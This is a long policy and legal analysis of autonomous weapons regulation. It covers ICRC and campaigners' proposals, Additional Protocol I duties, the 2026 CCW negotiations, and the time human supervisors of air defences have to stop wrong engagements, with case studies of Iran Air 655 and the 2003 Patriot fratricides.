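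The ICRC gives no figures for time, area or number of attacks. Ten minutes and nine hours are both limited durations, so a government could accept the principle without changing its practice. Treaties can be more exact. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons only if they carry fewer than ten submunitions and each one detects and attacks a single object. The American CBU-105 carries 40, so it clearly fails that test. A single limit would suit autonomous weapons less well, since an hour over open sea is safer than an hour over a town, but a treaty could set different limits for different surroundings.

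### What the campaigners would change

Stop Killer Robots shares the ICRC's two-part structure but tests weapons for human control rather than predictability. The campaign's *Our policies* calls for a ban on weapons that do not allow meaningful human control, such as those whose location or running time nobody can limit and those that could change their own mission limits without human approval. In Hepworth and colleagues' story, a vehicle that cannot reach its commander takes a longer detour than its orders allow. An armed version of that vehicle would fall under this ban even if its behaviour were easy to predict.

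Human Rights Watch (2021) adds a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, which would also cover weapons not specifically banned. It is also more concerned with policing. Its *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that police as well as armies are likely to use such weapons, and that human rights law applies in peace and war. This matters for sentry guns because guarding a quiet border is closer to policing than to combat, and police may kill only as a last resort, a much stricter rule than the one for soldiers in battle. The ICRC's 2026 paper leaves law enforcement aside, though its draft would forbid anti-personnel autonomous weapons "in all circumstances".

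Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons policy, would divide autonomous weapons by target profile. Moyes (2019) wrote in *Autonomy in weapons systems* that the group wanted to prohibit all systems that use sensors to identify people as targets. Article 36 (2024) also argues that states should regard autonomous weapons as "systems" or "processes" rather than physical objects. A camera on a mast, software in a command post and a gun two kilometres away could then form one autonomous weapon, and an inspector who looked only at the gun would miss this. In *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons*, the group complained that the Geneva draft of November 2024 did not clearly require users to understand a weapon in the place where they use it.

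All these groups want to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots would ban them "even when used with human control", by which it means limits on when and where they are used. Under its proposal, a fenced minefield or a sentry gun in an empty border strip would still be illegal.

### Whether a machine may choose a person

The ICRC has a practical reason for treating human targets differently from objects. A person's legal protection can change within seconds, and the signs of that change vary. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender and one raising a rifle to shoot may look much the same to a sensor. Some states regard a white flag as surrender, while others regard it only as a request to talk. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them keeps his protection, while one who steals them for the enemy loses it during the theft, and no sensor can detect the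 motive.

Better machines could weaken this reason, but the ICRC also has an ethical one that would still apply however good sensors became. Robert Sparrow developed it in *Robots and Respect* (2016), drawing on Thomas Nagel's 1972 essay *War and Massacre*. Nagel held that even in war people must treat their enemies as persons, so an attack must respond to the particular enemy and the threat he poses. Firing at a soldier who is firing at you meets this standard. Sparrow argues that a machine that picks out and kills people breaks the relationship between attacker and enemy, because nobody has considered the individual who dies. Automated Decision Research makes a related objection in *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* (2023), that such weapons reduce people to data and then use the data to harm them.

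In *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?* (2017), the philosopher Susanne Burri rejects the idea that a decision to attack is always morally flawed simply because a machine made it.

Their disagreement matters mostly for combatants. Killing a civilian who takes no part in the fighting is wrong whether a soldier or a machine selects him, so dignity adds little to the case against it. But the law allows a soldier to kill an enemy soldier who is neither wounded nor surrendering. Those who make the dignity argument must show why killing him becomes wrong when a machine selects him.

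Artillery makes it hard to show that autonomous weapons violate the dignity of the people they kill. A gunner who shells a trench kills soldiers he has never seen, and few people think this violates their dignity more than a rifle shot would. Sparrow's supporters can reply that somebody decided to attack that trench at that moment, and that an autonomous weapon removes this decision. That reply is convincing for a drone that roams a district looking for human shapes, but much less so for a sentry gun that a commander switches on for ten minutes as an assault begins across an empty field.

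The ICRC's better point about combatants is about restraint. A soldier may decide not to shoot even when the law allows it, for instance because the enemy in his sights is asleep. A machine that fires at whatever fits its target profile never makes that decision. This is a loss for the person in the sights, although soldiers also shoot people they should have spared.

Autonomous weapons have difficulty recognising surrender, which is a good reason to ban them now, to protect combatants as well as civilians. If machines one day recognised surrender reliably, most of the remaining case for a permanent ban would rest on dignity, which is a weaker reason.

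### The claim that machines would do better

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known case for the opposite view from 2007 onwards, most fully in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argued that a robot feels no fear or anger and does not have to shoot first to protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any shot that broke coded rules of war. To show how badly human troops can behave, he cited a 2006 US Army survey in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Arkin did not claim that such robots already existed, and in 2013 he supported a moratorium until they could meet the law's requirements.

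A speaker at a 2016 meeting made a similar point about the 2004 battle of Fallujah, where US Marines had a split second to tell fighters from civilians. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the speaker thought a machine might wait longer than a soldier before firing, but that people might never be able to predict what it would do in such a situation.

The ICRC answers that Arkin's side compares the wrong things, and that the real choice is between people who choose their targets and people who launch a weapon at targets they have not chosen. This is a fair correction, because the commander of an autonomous weapon may be frightened or careless too. The ICRC also claims that autonomy makes it harder for attackers to limit the effects of an attack, but it infers this from how the weapons work, not from measurements. No public trial appears to have tested whether machines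 or soldiers make fewer mistakes about whom to shoot in realistic fighting.

The limited later evidence does not settle the matter. The ICRC (2026) points out that today's most technologically advanced conflicts have brought widespread devastation and no better outcomes for civilians. That is a good reason to doubt salesmen who promise humane weapons, but it is weak evidence for or against Arkin's robot, since people chose most of the targets in those wars. Air defences have a better record, but they shoot at objects rather than people.

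Armies could also get much of the benefit Arkin hoped for without letting machines choose targets. If software became good at recognising surrender, an army could use it to block a soldier's shot, while still requiring a person to approve every attack. This approach would not help where jamming cuts the link to the operator.

### Targets with people inside

Tanks, warships and fighter jets have crews, but the ICRC counts all three as military objectives by nature. An autonomous weapon could therefore attack them within the limits, although people would probably die. The ban would apply only if the target profile represented the people themselves.

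If dignity is the reason for the ban, the line between targeting people and targeting objects is hard to defend, because when a machine chooses a tank as its target and the driver dies, a machine's choice has also killed a person. The ICRC seems aware of the problem. In its 2021 paper, it contrasted weapons that target people with those that target "unmanned" objects such as missiles, and conceded in a footnote that the ethical concerns could extend to crewed aircraft, vehicles and buildings.

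The practical reason supports the line much better. A tank is easier to recognise than a combatant, and it stays a military object for longer. The line is still imperfect, since a crew may try to surrender while inside the tank, and a weapon that recognises the tank's shape cannot detect this.

Unlike the ICRC, Amoroso and Tamburrini count an attack on a crewed aircraft as an attack on people. Under the ICRC's plan, Patriot could fire at an enemy jet in automatic mode. The ICRC's plan is also looser on sentry guns, because none of its rules would apply if a guard approved each shot, even with civilians nearby.

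### What would happen to weapons in service

The table applies the ICRC's plan to particular weapons. The entries are inferences from its wording and from how the weapons work.

| Weapon and mode | Under the ICRC's plan | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Super aEgis II, autonomous mode | Banned | Its targets are people |
| Anti-personnel mine | Banned | A person sets it off |
| Phalanx against missiles | Allowed within limits | Keeping civilian aircraft out of range |
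| Patriot, automatic mode | Allowed within limits | Telling airliners from military aircraft |
| Trophy | Allowed within limits | Bystanders near the tank |
| Brimstone, search mode | Allowed within limits | Civilians near the vehicles it finds |
| Harpy | Allowed within limits | Long searches without an operator |

Air bases in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates could probably keep the Super aEgis II, but only if its maker first removed the autonomous mode. The ban covers weapons "designed or used" to target people, so a promise to use only the password mode would not be enough. The plan exempts the non-autonomous use of a weapon with several modes from its limits, but not from its bans.

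The ICRC regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, so the new ban would cover anti-personnel mines. That would change nothing for members of the 1997 treaty that already bans them. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and they would have to give up these mines if they joined the new one, unless negotiators left mines out. Anti-vehicle mines would fall under the limits instead. A mine that reacts only to weight would have trouble meeting them, because a loaded bus can be heavy enough to set it off.

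Phalanx fits the plan when it shoots at missiles, but boats are a more difficult case. A navy's missile boat is military by nature, but a civilian speedboat that fighters have packed with explosives is military only by use. Phalanx cannot distinguish that speedboat from a harmless one, so a person would have to select each boat as a target.

Harpy is easier to permit under the ICRC's limits than under a rule of human choice, because military radars are on the ICRC's list of permitted targets. The ICRC uses loitering weapons launched at radars to illustrate how a commander may weigh the military advantage of several linked strikes. The original model could still fail the supervision rule, because it has no mode that lets an operator intervene. Harpy NG has a supervised mode, which suggests that supervision is feasible at least some of the time, though defenders of the original model might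 say that it is not feasible when the enemy is jamming.

### Whether the plan would outlaw accepted defences

This proposal would largely preserve the defences that have protected ships and towns for decades, though critics often warn that a ban would eliminate them. The ICRC based its limits on existing military practice, in which most autonomous weapons attack objects, run for short periods and stay in one place under supervision. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* likewise accepts that some autonomous weapons have existed for years within such limits. Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2022) adds that a ban on targeting people would not change what most militaries do.

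The critics do have a point about the requirement that no civilians be present. Iron Dome protects populated towns, and a tank with Trophy may have to drive down a busy street. Read literally, the ICRC's 2026 wording would forbid both uses.

The ICRC's 2021 paper allows a narrower reading, because it discusses civilians "within the area where an AWS can apply force" and mentions air exclusion zones. For Iron Dome, that area is mainly the sky, which a government can close to civilian aircraft, although fragments still fall on the town. This reading does not help Trophy much, because its explosive charges go off beside the tank. The 2024 draft is also less strict and calls for limits on location "to avoid concentrations of civilians". A treaty would have to specify which version applies, and the simplest solution would be a separate clause for weapons that only intercept projectiles.

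The C-RAM system, which protects bases with the land version of Phalanx, shows that such a clause could be demanding. It takes account of civilian flight paths, as larger air defences do, and its rounds self-destruct if they miss. A speaker at the ICRC's 2016 meeting said that nobody had reported harm to bystanders in the previous 11 years. This is one speaker's account of one system, but it suggests that a defensive gun can operate near people without a person choosing each target.

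### Banning a weapon before armies depend on it

The ICRC wants an early ban on autonomous weapons that target people because states have found it easiest to give up weapons they had not yet fielded. They renounced certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995, before either reached the battlefield. Anti-personnel mines had long been in use when a treaty banned them. The treaty sharply reduced the number of victims, but military powers have been unwilling to give up mines before their rivals do. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving the treaty.

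Timing may not explain all of this, since blinding lasers were probably less useful to armies than mines. An autonomous gun that guards a front line without a radio link seems closer to a mine in usefulness, especially for an army short of soldiers.

Armies may already be starting to field such guns. In 2021 the ICRC knew of no anti-personnel autonomous weapons in use apart from mines. That year, a United Nations panel on Libya reported that forces there had pursued retreating fighters with drones, including the Turkish Kargu-2, which could attack without a data link. The panel did not establish whether any attack took place without an operator. Human Rights Watch (2026), together with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, warned in November of growing reports that armed forces were already testing and deploying autonomous weapons. The groups did not say how many of these weapons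 target people. If armies come to rely on such weapons, their governments will have much more to lose by signing a ban.

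## Whether the law of war already requires a human decision in each attack

The ICRC wants a new treaty on autonomous weapons, while the United States and Russia say that existing law is enough. How much a new treaty would add depends on what the law of war already requires of a crew that switches on an autonomous mode. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, negotiated in the 1970s. States disagree about whether those rules require that a person be able to judge and stop each strike.

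### The rules in Additional Protocol I

Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Under this definition, a Phalanx shooting at a missile is an attack, and so is a Harpy diving on a radar. The article does not limit how long an attack may last or how much ground it may cover.

Article 51 forbids indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if it is not directed at a specific military objective, or if it uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The article also forbids bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single target, and it contains the rule of proportionality.

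Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, to choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and to refrain from any attack likely to cause excessive harm. A separate clause requires that an attack "be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Much of the argument about supervision depends on this clause, which does not specify who must cancel or suspend the attack.

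Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances.

About 175 states have joined the Protocol, but the United States, Israel, Türkiye, India and Pakistan have not. Israel makes Harpy and has reportedly sold it to Türkiye and India, so several of its likely users are outside the treaty. These countries must still obey customary law, the rules that states follow because they believe they are legally required to. The ICRC published a list of such rules in 2005, and the United States criticised the method used to compile it.

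| Article | Subject | Position of states outside the Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | Definition of an attack | They generally use the same definition |
| 51 | Indiscriminate attacks and proportionality | Custom binds them |
| 57 | Verification, choice of weapon, decision to launch | Custom binds them, though they dispute details |
| 57 | Cancelling or suspending an attack | Custom binds them, according to the ICRC's list (Rule 19) |
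| 36 | Reviews of new weapons | Probably not custom; the United States reviews its weapons under its own rules |

According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said in Geneva on 4 September 2026 that accepting the group's report did not mean accepting its formulations as settled customary law. Türkiye would review weapons only as far as its own obligations required.

### Who must judge, and when

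In May 2025 the chair of the Geneva talks, Robert in den Bosch, asked governments whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and attacks its target. *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025) records that Australia, Brazil, France and Germany answered no. Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before the weapon selects a target. France wanted commanders to set limits on time, area and targets, and thought some situations also call for the ability to switch the weapon off, where feasible.

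The wording of Article 57 favours the view that the law does not require a human decision at the moment of each strike. Its main duties fall on planners and commanders, who are often far from the target and may finish their work hours before impact. Artillery shells are also lawful, although nobody can recall them once fired. The duty to cancel an attack arises only when a problem becomes apparent, so a crew that has taken all feasible care and learned of no problem has arguably complied with the article.

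Human Rights Watch disagreed at the same meeting. It argued that proportionality requires a person to judge, at the time of a specific attack, whether the civilian harm would be excessive. A judgement made long before may be out of date, and an off switch helps only if the operator has time to use it. Mexico wanted people to be able to intervene when the situation on the ground changes. Austria cited Article 57 and Rule 19 as evidence that existing law links control to predictability.

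The best argument for their reading is that an army could otherwise escape the duty to cancel an attack by buying a weapon that nobody watches or can recall, because its crew would be less likely to learn of a reason to cancel. In his Leiden doctoral thesis, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, Saxon (2016) fears that as weapons get faster, people will become mere "programmers of the law". He wants designers to slow weapons down enough for their users to reason while the weapons operate.

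Some governments denied that the law already contains a separate rule on human control. The United States said that neither treaty nor custom contains one, and that control is only one of several ways to comply with the law. Australia agreed, though it supported the draft's phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", under which the amount and timing of control vary with the weapon and its surroundings. Britain also accepted that human control is not a separate requirement, but called it essential for obeying existing rules. Even supporters of the draft's phrase, such as Brazil and Germany, say that direct control is not always necessary, which makes it hard to claim that custom requires a person to approve each strike.

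However, Article 57 requires more than governments sometimes admit, because it obliges a commander to choose, among feasible means, those that limit civilian harm. If the radio link works, and supervision would probably save civilians without compromising the mission, the commander of a Harpy NG already has a legal duty to choose its supervised mode. If the enemy is jamming the link, supervision may not be feasible, and the duty then applies to where and for how long the weapon searches.

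### One Harpy sortie and the size of an attack

Saxon writes that the last human decision about a Harpy is whether to launch it. The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, disputed this in a June 2015 e-mail to him, saying that a person is always in the loop when its systems acquire targets and that current systems no longer had the loitering mode. But its promotional material described Harpy as loitering for many hours and detecting, engaging and destroying radars autonomously. The example below assumes a weapon that works as that material describes.

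Suppose a crew launches a Harpy NG in its autonomous mode at 20:00 to search an area of 20 by 30 kilometres for up to nine hours. The enemy is known to use a mobile radar at four sites in the area, and photographs taken at 19:00 show no civilians near any of them. At midnight, a group of families takes shelter in an empty school beside one of the sites. At 03:10, the radar crew parks at that site and switches on the radar, and the Harpy dives at it.

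Whether the crew obeyed the law depends largely on what counts as the attack. If the whole sortie is one attack, the crew probably complied, unless it should have expected people to move during the night. It verified the area and weighed the likely harm at the start, using photographs that were an hour old. It didn't know about the families, so nothing became apparent that would have required it to cancel the attack.

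If the dive alone is the attack, the crew almost certainly broke the law, because at 03:10 nobody verified the radar's position or considered the school. But this reading is too broad, because the crew would also have failed to verify a radar that switched on in an empty desert. It would make every wide search unlawful and would be hard to apply to anti-vehicle mines, which most states still regard as lawful.

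It makes more sense to treat the attack as lasting from launch to impact, because a clause about suspending an attack implies that the attack has some duration. The commander may then make the main judgement at 20:00, but the duty to cancel lasts until 03:10. If a reconnaissance drone filmed the families at midnight, the crew had to call the weapon off if they could. If they had no way to, a court would have to ask whether the commander should have chosen a shorter search, a smaller area or a weapon with a radio link.

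Negotiators faced a similar problem with mines. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, the general feeling was that an attack takes place whenever a mine directly endangers a person. If the same idea applied to Harpy, an attack would take place when the families arrived and came into danger, four hours after launch.

How much counts as one attack also affects the proportionality judgement. Suppose the radar is equally likely to be at any of the four sites, and the staff expect no civilian deaths at three of them and eight at the fourth. The expected toll for the sortie is then two. A commander might accept two deaths for a radar that threatens many aircraft but refuse to accept eight. Treating the sortie as one attack can therefore make it seem lawful even when a strike on the fourth site would be unlawful. Britain, Germany and several other states declared when they joined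 the Protocol that they would measure military advantage over the attack as a whole. That is sensible when several strikes serve one plan, but it does not justify averaging away a known danger to one group of people.

When the danger is known in advance, the duty to take precautions largely solves the problem, since the crew can redraw the search area to leave out the fourth site. For dangers that arise after launch, the length of the search matters most. Article 51 also has a rule against treating separate targets in a town as one, which would count against a commander who launched six Harpies against every radar in a region with several towns and called it a single attack. That rule was written with area bombing in mind, though, so applying it to six precise weapons would extend it somewhat.

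The argument over what counts as one attack hardly matters for Phalanx. Whether the attack is one burst or a two-hour passage through a strait, the crew expects to hit missiles over the sea and must keep friendly aircraft away.

### New software in an old weapon

Article 36 reviews take place before a weapon reaches the front. A reviewer could approve Harpy for open country and advise against using it over towns, since reviewers must decide whether a weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. But a reviewer examines the weapon's normal, expected use, and a favourable review does not excuse a commander who uses it differently.

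The article covers "new" weapons, but whether it covers an old weapon with new software is less clear. The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapon reviews includes existing weapons that have been modified in a way that changes their function. Under the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS, states would review any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or on its likely effects.

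That test works well for big changes. The change that let Phalanx fire at boats as well as missiles would clearly need a review, because boats carry people. Brimstone's search mode would also need one if a software update added trucks to its stored vehicle profiles, because farmers and hauliers use trucks too.

Smaller changes are harder to judge. Suppose a developer retrains a drone's recognition model every two weeks on new images from the front. No single update may seem significant, but after ten of them the drone may respond to quite different objects from those the reviewers saw. A state could address this by comparing each version with the last one that passed a full review, not just with the previous version. The draft did not require this. It also let each state decide what "significant" means for its own weapons, and states seldom publish their reviews.

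### When nobody intended the unlawful strike

If the Harpy in the example had killed the families, prosecutors would struggle to convict anyone. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive harm. The crew aimed at a radar and did not know about the school.

Charging a more senior officer would not help much. A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent crimes by subordinates if he knew or should have known about them, but here there was no crime to prevent, because a Harpy cannot commit one and its crew did not.

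Some courts have accepted a lower degree of fault. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Galić case that the Protocol's term "wilful" can include reckless attacks on civilians. A commander who launched an attack knowing that refugees were streaming into the area might be guilty under that ruling. Judges at the International Criminal Court have interpreted intent more narrowly. Carelessness alone would not be enough for guilt under either approach.

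Governments disagree about whether this is a gap. In a March 2026 Reuters report carried by ThePrint, in den Bosch said that some states want new rules to close what they see as gaps in accountability. The United States and Russia replied that existing law suffices.

Ordinary weapons leave a similar gap. In 2015 an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US military concluded that the crew did not know it was firing at a hospital. It disciplined 16 people and charged none of them with a crime. Investigators could trace a chain of human errors at Kunduz. With an autonomous weapon, they may not find anyone who made a mistake, because a learned recognition system may strike a bus even when everyone involved has followed the procedures.

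The state remains responsible even when no individual is guilty. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, whatever they intended, and may have to pay compensation. Victims, however, have few courts in which to enforce this obligation.

The December 2025 draft would have required states to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law. It also asked them to train personnel in a weapon's limitations and to provide interfaces that users can understand. These measures would make prosecutions somewhat easier, because an officer who was taught that a weapon confuses tractors with tanks can't easily claim that he did not know.

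### What states agreed in September 2026

The GGE's report of September 2026, which contains the description of autonomous weapons in paragraph 25, also deals with control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the talks on 1 September, urged governments to keep four measures from the draft:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether the use of the weapon meets legal obligations
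- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area, the scale and the number of engagements
- a guarantee that only a person can change the target and mission parameters
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

The December version had been more exact on some points. It allowed a weapon to destroy or disable itself as an alternative to timely deactivation by an operator. It also barred a weapon from significantly changing its mission, "including through real-time machine learning", unless a person intervened.

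These measures seem to have survived in some form. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial transcript of a preparatory meeting held the week after the report's adoption, records in den Bosch saying that the group agreed on a requirement of control and human judgement, on how people exercise it, and on related measures. Türkiye's delegate was still referring to the paragraph on mission parameters on the last day. Human Rights Watch does not list the limits on time and area among the group's deletions.

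Deletions had begun well before the last day. In March 2026, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), Belgium warned against a "consensus spree", in which delegations might keep removing paragraphs until nobody objected. The ICRC complained in August that the draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. The December draft had still asked states to confine these weapons to military objects within a defined perimeter.

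On 3 September in den Bosch himself removed a paragraph under which states would not manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot comply with the law. Some governments rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken duties they already had. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion, and Armenia had wanted a provision on transfers. Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum and warned that further deletions would endanger the whole package, according to the United Nations transcript. The American delegate praised the draft's structure that day and described the remaining work on legal wording as "a technical exercise".

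The final text was weaker still. According to Human Rights Watch, it no longer refers to the design and development of weapons, to ethical considerations, or to weapons being predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It also cites only IHL, whereas the draft cited international law in general. Human Rights Watch says Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on these changes, which is consistent with press reports of a long closed session on the last day. Austria said only that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

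In den Bosch described the scope a little differently, as "international law applicable in armed conflict". That could include some human rights law, because human rights law still applies during war. The difference would matter mainly for border sentry guns.

Losing the word "predictable" matters less for the legality of a strike than it may seem, because the ICRC regarded that requirement as a way of applying the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks, which remains law whatever the report contains. On the last day, the text apparently still banned the use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, and in den Bosch says that users must be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects. But governments gave up a common standard for testing, so each can now decide how reliable a weapon must be before its effects count as foreseeable.

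Another change of wording could matter. On 1 September Human Rights Watch asked the group to put "human" before both "judgment" and "control". The Turkish delegate and In den Bosch later spoke of "control and human judgment". If that becomes the agreed phrase, a government could argue that a software limit on the search area counts as control even if no person watches the weapon. Most supporters of control before launch would accept that argument, provided a person sets the limit.

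### The Review Conference and the General Assembly votes

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. The conference gave the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how IHL applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 they are to recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol to the CCW, as Anews reported. The parties still decide by consensus.

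Support for binding rules has grown much faster than agreement on them. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots. A year later, 76 states favoured negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, a majority. During the November conference, the campaign counted more than 95 states that wanted a treaty.

The UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, has moved in the same direction. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), its resolution of 1 December 2025, followed others in 2023 and 2024. It asked the CCW's parties to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". In the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, 156 states had voted for the draft. In October 2026 the committee went further and called for negotiations, with 163 votes in favour.

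These resolutions are not binding, and they don't support the claim that existing law already requires a human decision in each attack, since a government that thought so would have less need to ask for a new rule. A state can want a treaty to clarify a rule it believes exists, but Austria stopped short of saying the rule exists in 2025. It said that the draft's phrase on control was not too far from existing law, but that the new technology called for a new concept.

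Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said after the conference that the path to binding law "is still open". Russia had told the preparatory meeting in September that its position was unchanged. Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions and wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of human control. The Assembly could start its own negotiations if the CCW fails.

### What a binding text would change for weapons in service

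A protocol based on the agreed measures would bind only the states that accepted it, and would probably leave every weapon described so far in service. The following assessments are based on the draft measures and how each weapon works.

Phalanx and the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis would need few changes. Their crews already decide when the automatic mode runs, set the target parameters and can switch it off. A commander might also have to set an end time and a maximum number of engagements, which crews do not necessarily do now. A fixed maximum could be dangerous against a mass attack, so negotiators would probably have to let crews raise it during the attack.

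The original Harpy would be more of a problem because its crew cannot call it off. It could still comply with the December wording if it reliably destroyed or disabled itself when the search ended, but that would not protect people who moved next to a radar during the search. Harpy NG could meet the deactivation requirement in its supervised mode.

The Super aEgis II could keep its autonomous mode because the agreed elements do not ban weapons that target people, an omission that the ICRC and Human Rights Watch both regretted. The gun's users would have to limit the area and time in which it operates. The ordinary law of war would still forbid them to use it where it might shoot civilians or surrendering soldiers, which rules out most places where anyone would want to put one.

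Drones with learned recognition could keep their software as long as it did not change the mission by itself during flight. Retraining at a base would still be allowed, with a review if the changes were significant. Users would have to understand the drones' likely effects, but because the word "explainable" was removed, nobody would have to explain why a drone selected one vehicle over another.

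A commander who sent a Harpy NG over the same 600 square kilometres for nine hours would have set limits on the target type, the area and the time. The weapon has one warhead, so it could carry out only one engagement. The drafts set no time limit that nine hours would exceed, so the sortie's legality would still depend on Article 57 and on what the commander could reasonably expect to happen during the night.

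## Whether a human supervisor can stop a wrong engagement in time

The crew of an air defence system can watch the weapon and stop it, and all three views of human control rely on this veto for some defences. The veto's usefulness depends on how many seconds the crew has to act and what it knows at the start.

### How many seconds a supervisor has

Warning time equals the distance at which the radar detects a threat, divided by the threat's speed. Missiles that skim the sea give little warning because the curve of the Earth hides them until they are close. Radar engineers estimate the horizon in kilometres as 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the two heights in metres. For an antenna 10 metres above the water and a missile at 3 metres, that comes to about 20 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, leaves about 67 seconds of warning,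 and one flying at 700 metres per second leaves about 29.

The crew cannot use all of this time. The machine first has to track and classify the object. Six seconds is a reasonable allowance for this, since Britain's Rapier needed that long from detection to launch. The interceptor must also meet the missile at a safe distance. If that distance is two kilometres and the interceptor averages 600 metres per second, the crew loses another 10 seconds against the slower missile and six against the faster one. The table applies these assumptions to a single threat.

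| Threat | First detected at | Warning time | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone at 50 m/s | 20 km | 400 s | 351 s |
| Missile at 300 m/s | 20 km | 67 s | 51 s |
| Missile at 300 m/s | 10 km | 33 s | 17 s |
| Missile at 700 m/s | 20 km | 29 s | 16 s |
| Missile at 700 m/s | 10 km | 14 s | 2 s |

Research on self-driving cars gives a rough idea of how long a person needs to take over from a machine. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about two and 26 seconds. Driving differs from air defence, but in both cases someone who has been watching a machine must suddenly act.

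With 51 seconds, even the slowest of those drivers could have approved or vetoed a shot. With 16 or 17 seconds the quicker ones could have, and with two seconds hardly anyone could. Approval and veto take about the same time, but an operator who is slow to approve (L3) may let a real missile hit the ship, while one who is slow to veto (L4) lets a wrong shot go ahead.

These figures make the supervisor's task look easier than it is. The car alerted its drivers to take over, but no alarm sounds when a computer classifies a friendly jet as a missile. The crew may also face several threats at once, and if five slower missiles arrived together, it would have about 10 seconds for each. Phalanx fires so late that its crew, like Trophy's, can in practice only choose whether to leave the weapon on.

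Supervisors have more time when the object is a friendly or civilian aircraft, because radar can usually detect it from much further away. In the best-documented mistakes, crews had a minute or more.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian boats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board. A person was in the loop, since the captain authorised the shots and the ship's Aegis system did not choose the target by itself.

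The ship's computers had largely correct data. Their recordings showed the airliner climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members told the captain that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. One operator had picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The ship's radio warnings went unanswered, and the captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The captain of a nearby American frigate, the Sides, was following the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat.

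The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. It found that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major part. Having a human decide at the moment of attack did not protect the airliner, because the crew had already settled on an explanation and took the evidence as confirming it. An automatic mode might not have spared it either, since that would have depended on the limits the crew had set.

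The captain also knew the danger of waiting. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit the American frigate Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Stark's Phalanx was on standby and never fired. Any safeguard that makes crews hesitate also has to be judged against cases like this.

### The two Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18. These were two of Patriot's 11 missile engagements in that war, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and took part in the Army's later study of what went wrong.

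The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The rules of engagement allowed batteries to fire at such missiles in self-defence, and a battery fired at the Tornado, killing both men aboard. Hawley's account implies, but does not state, that the battery was in automatic mode. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, which is close to the 51 seconds calculated above for a subsonic missile.

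After that loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They had batteries keep the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". This added an improvised approval step to a supervised mode.

The F-18 was shot down under this arrangement. Electromagnetic interference between radars created a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired at once. The interceptor switched on its seeker as it neared the missile's supposed position, found the F-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

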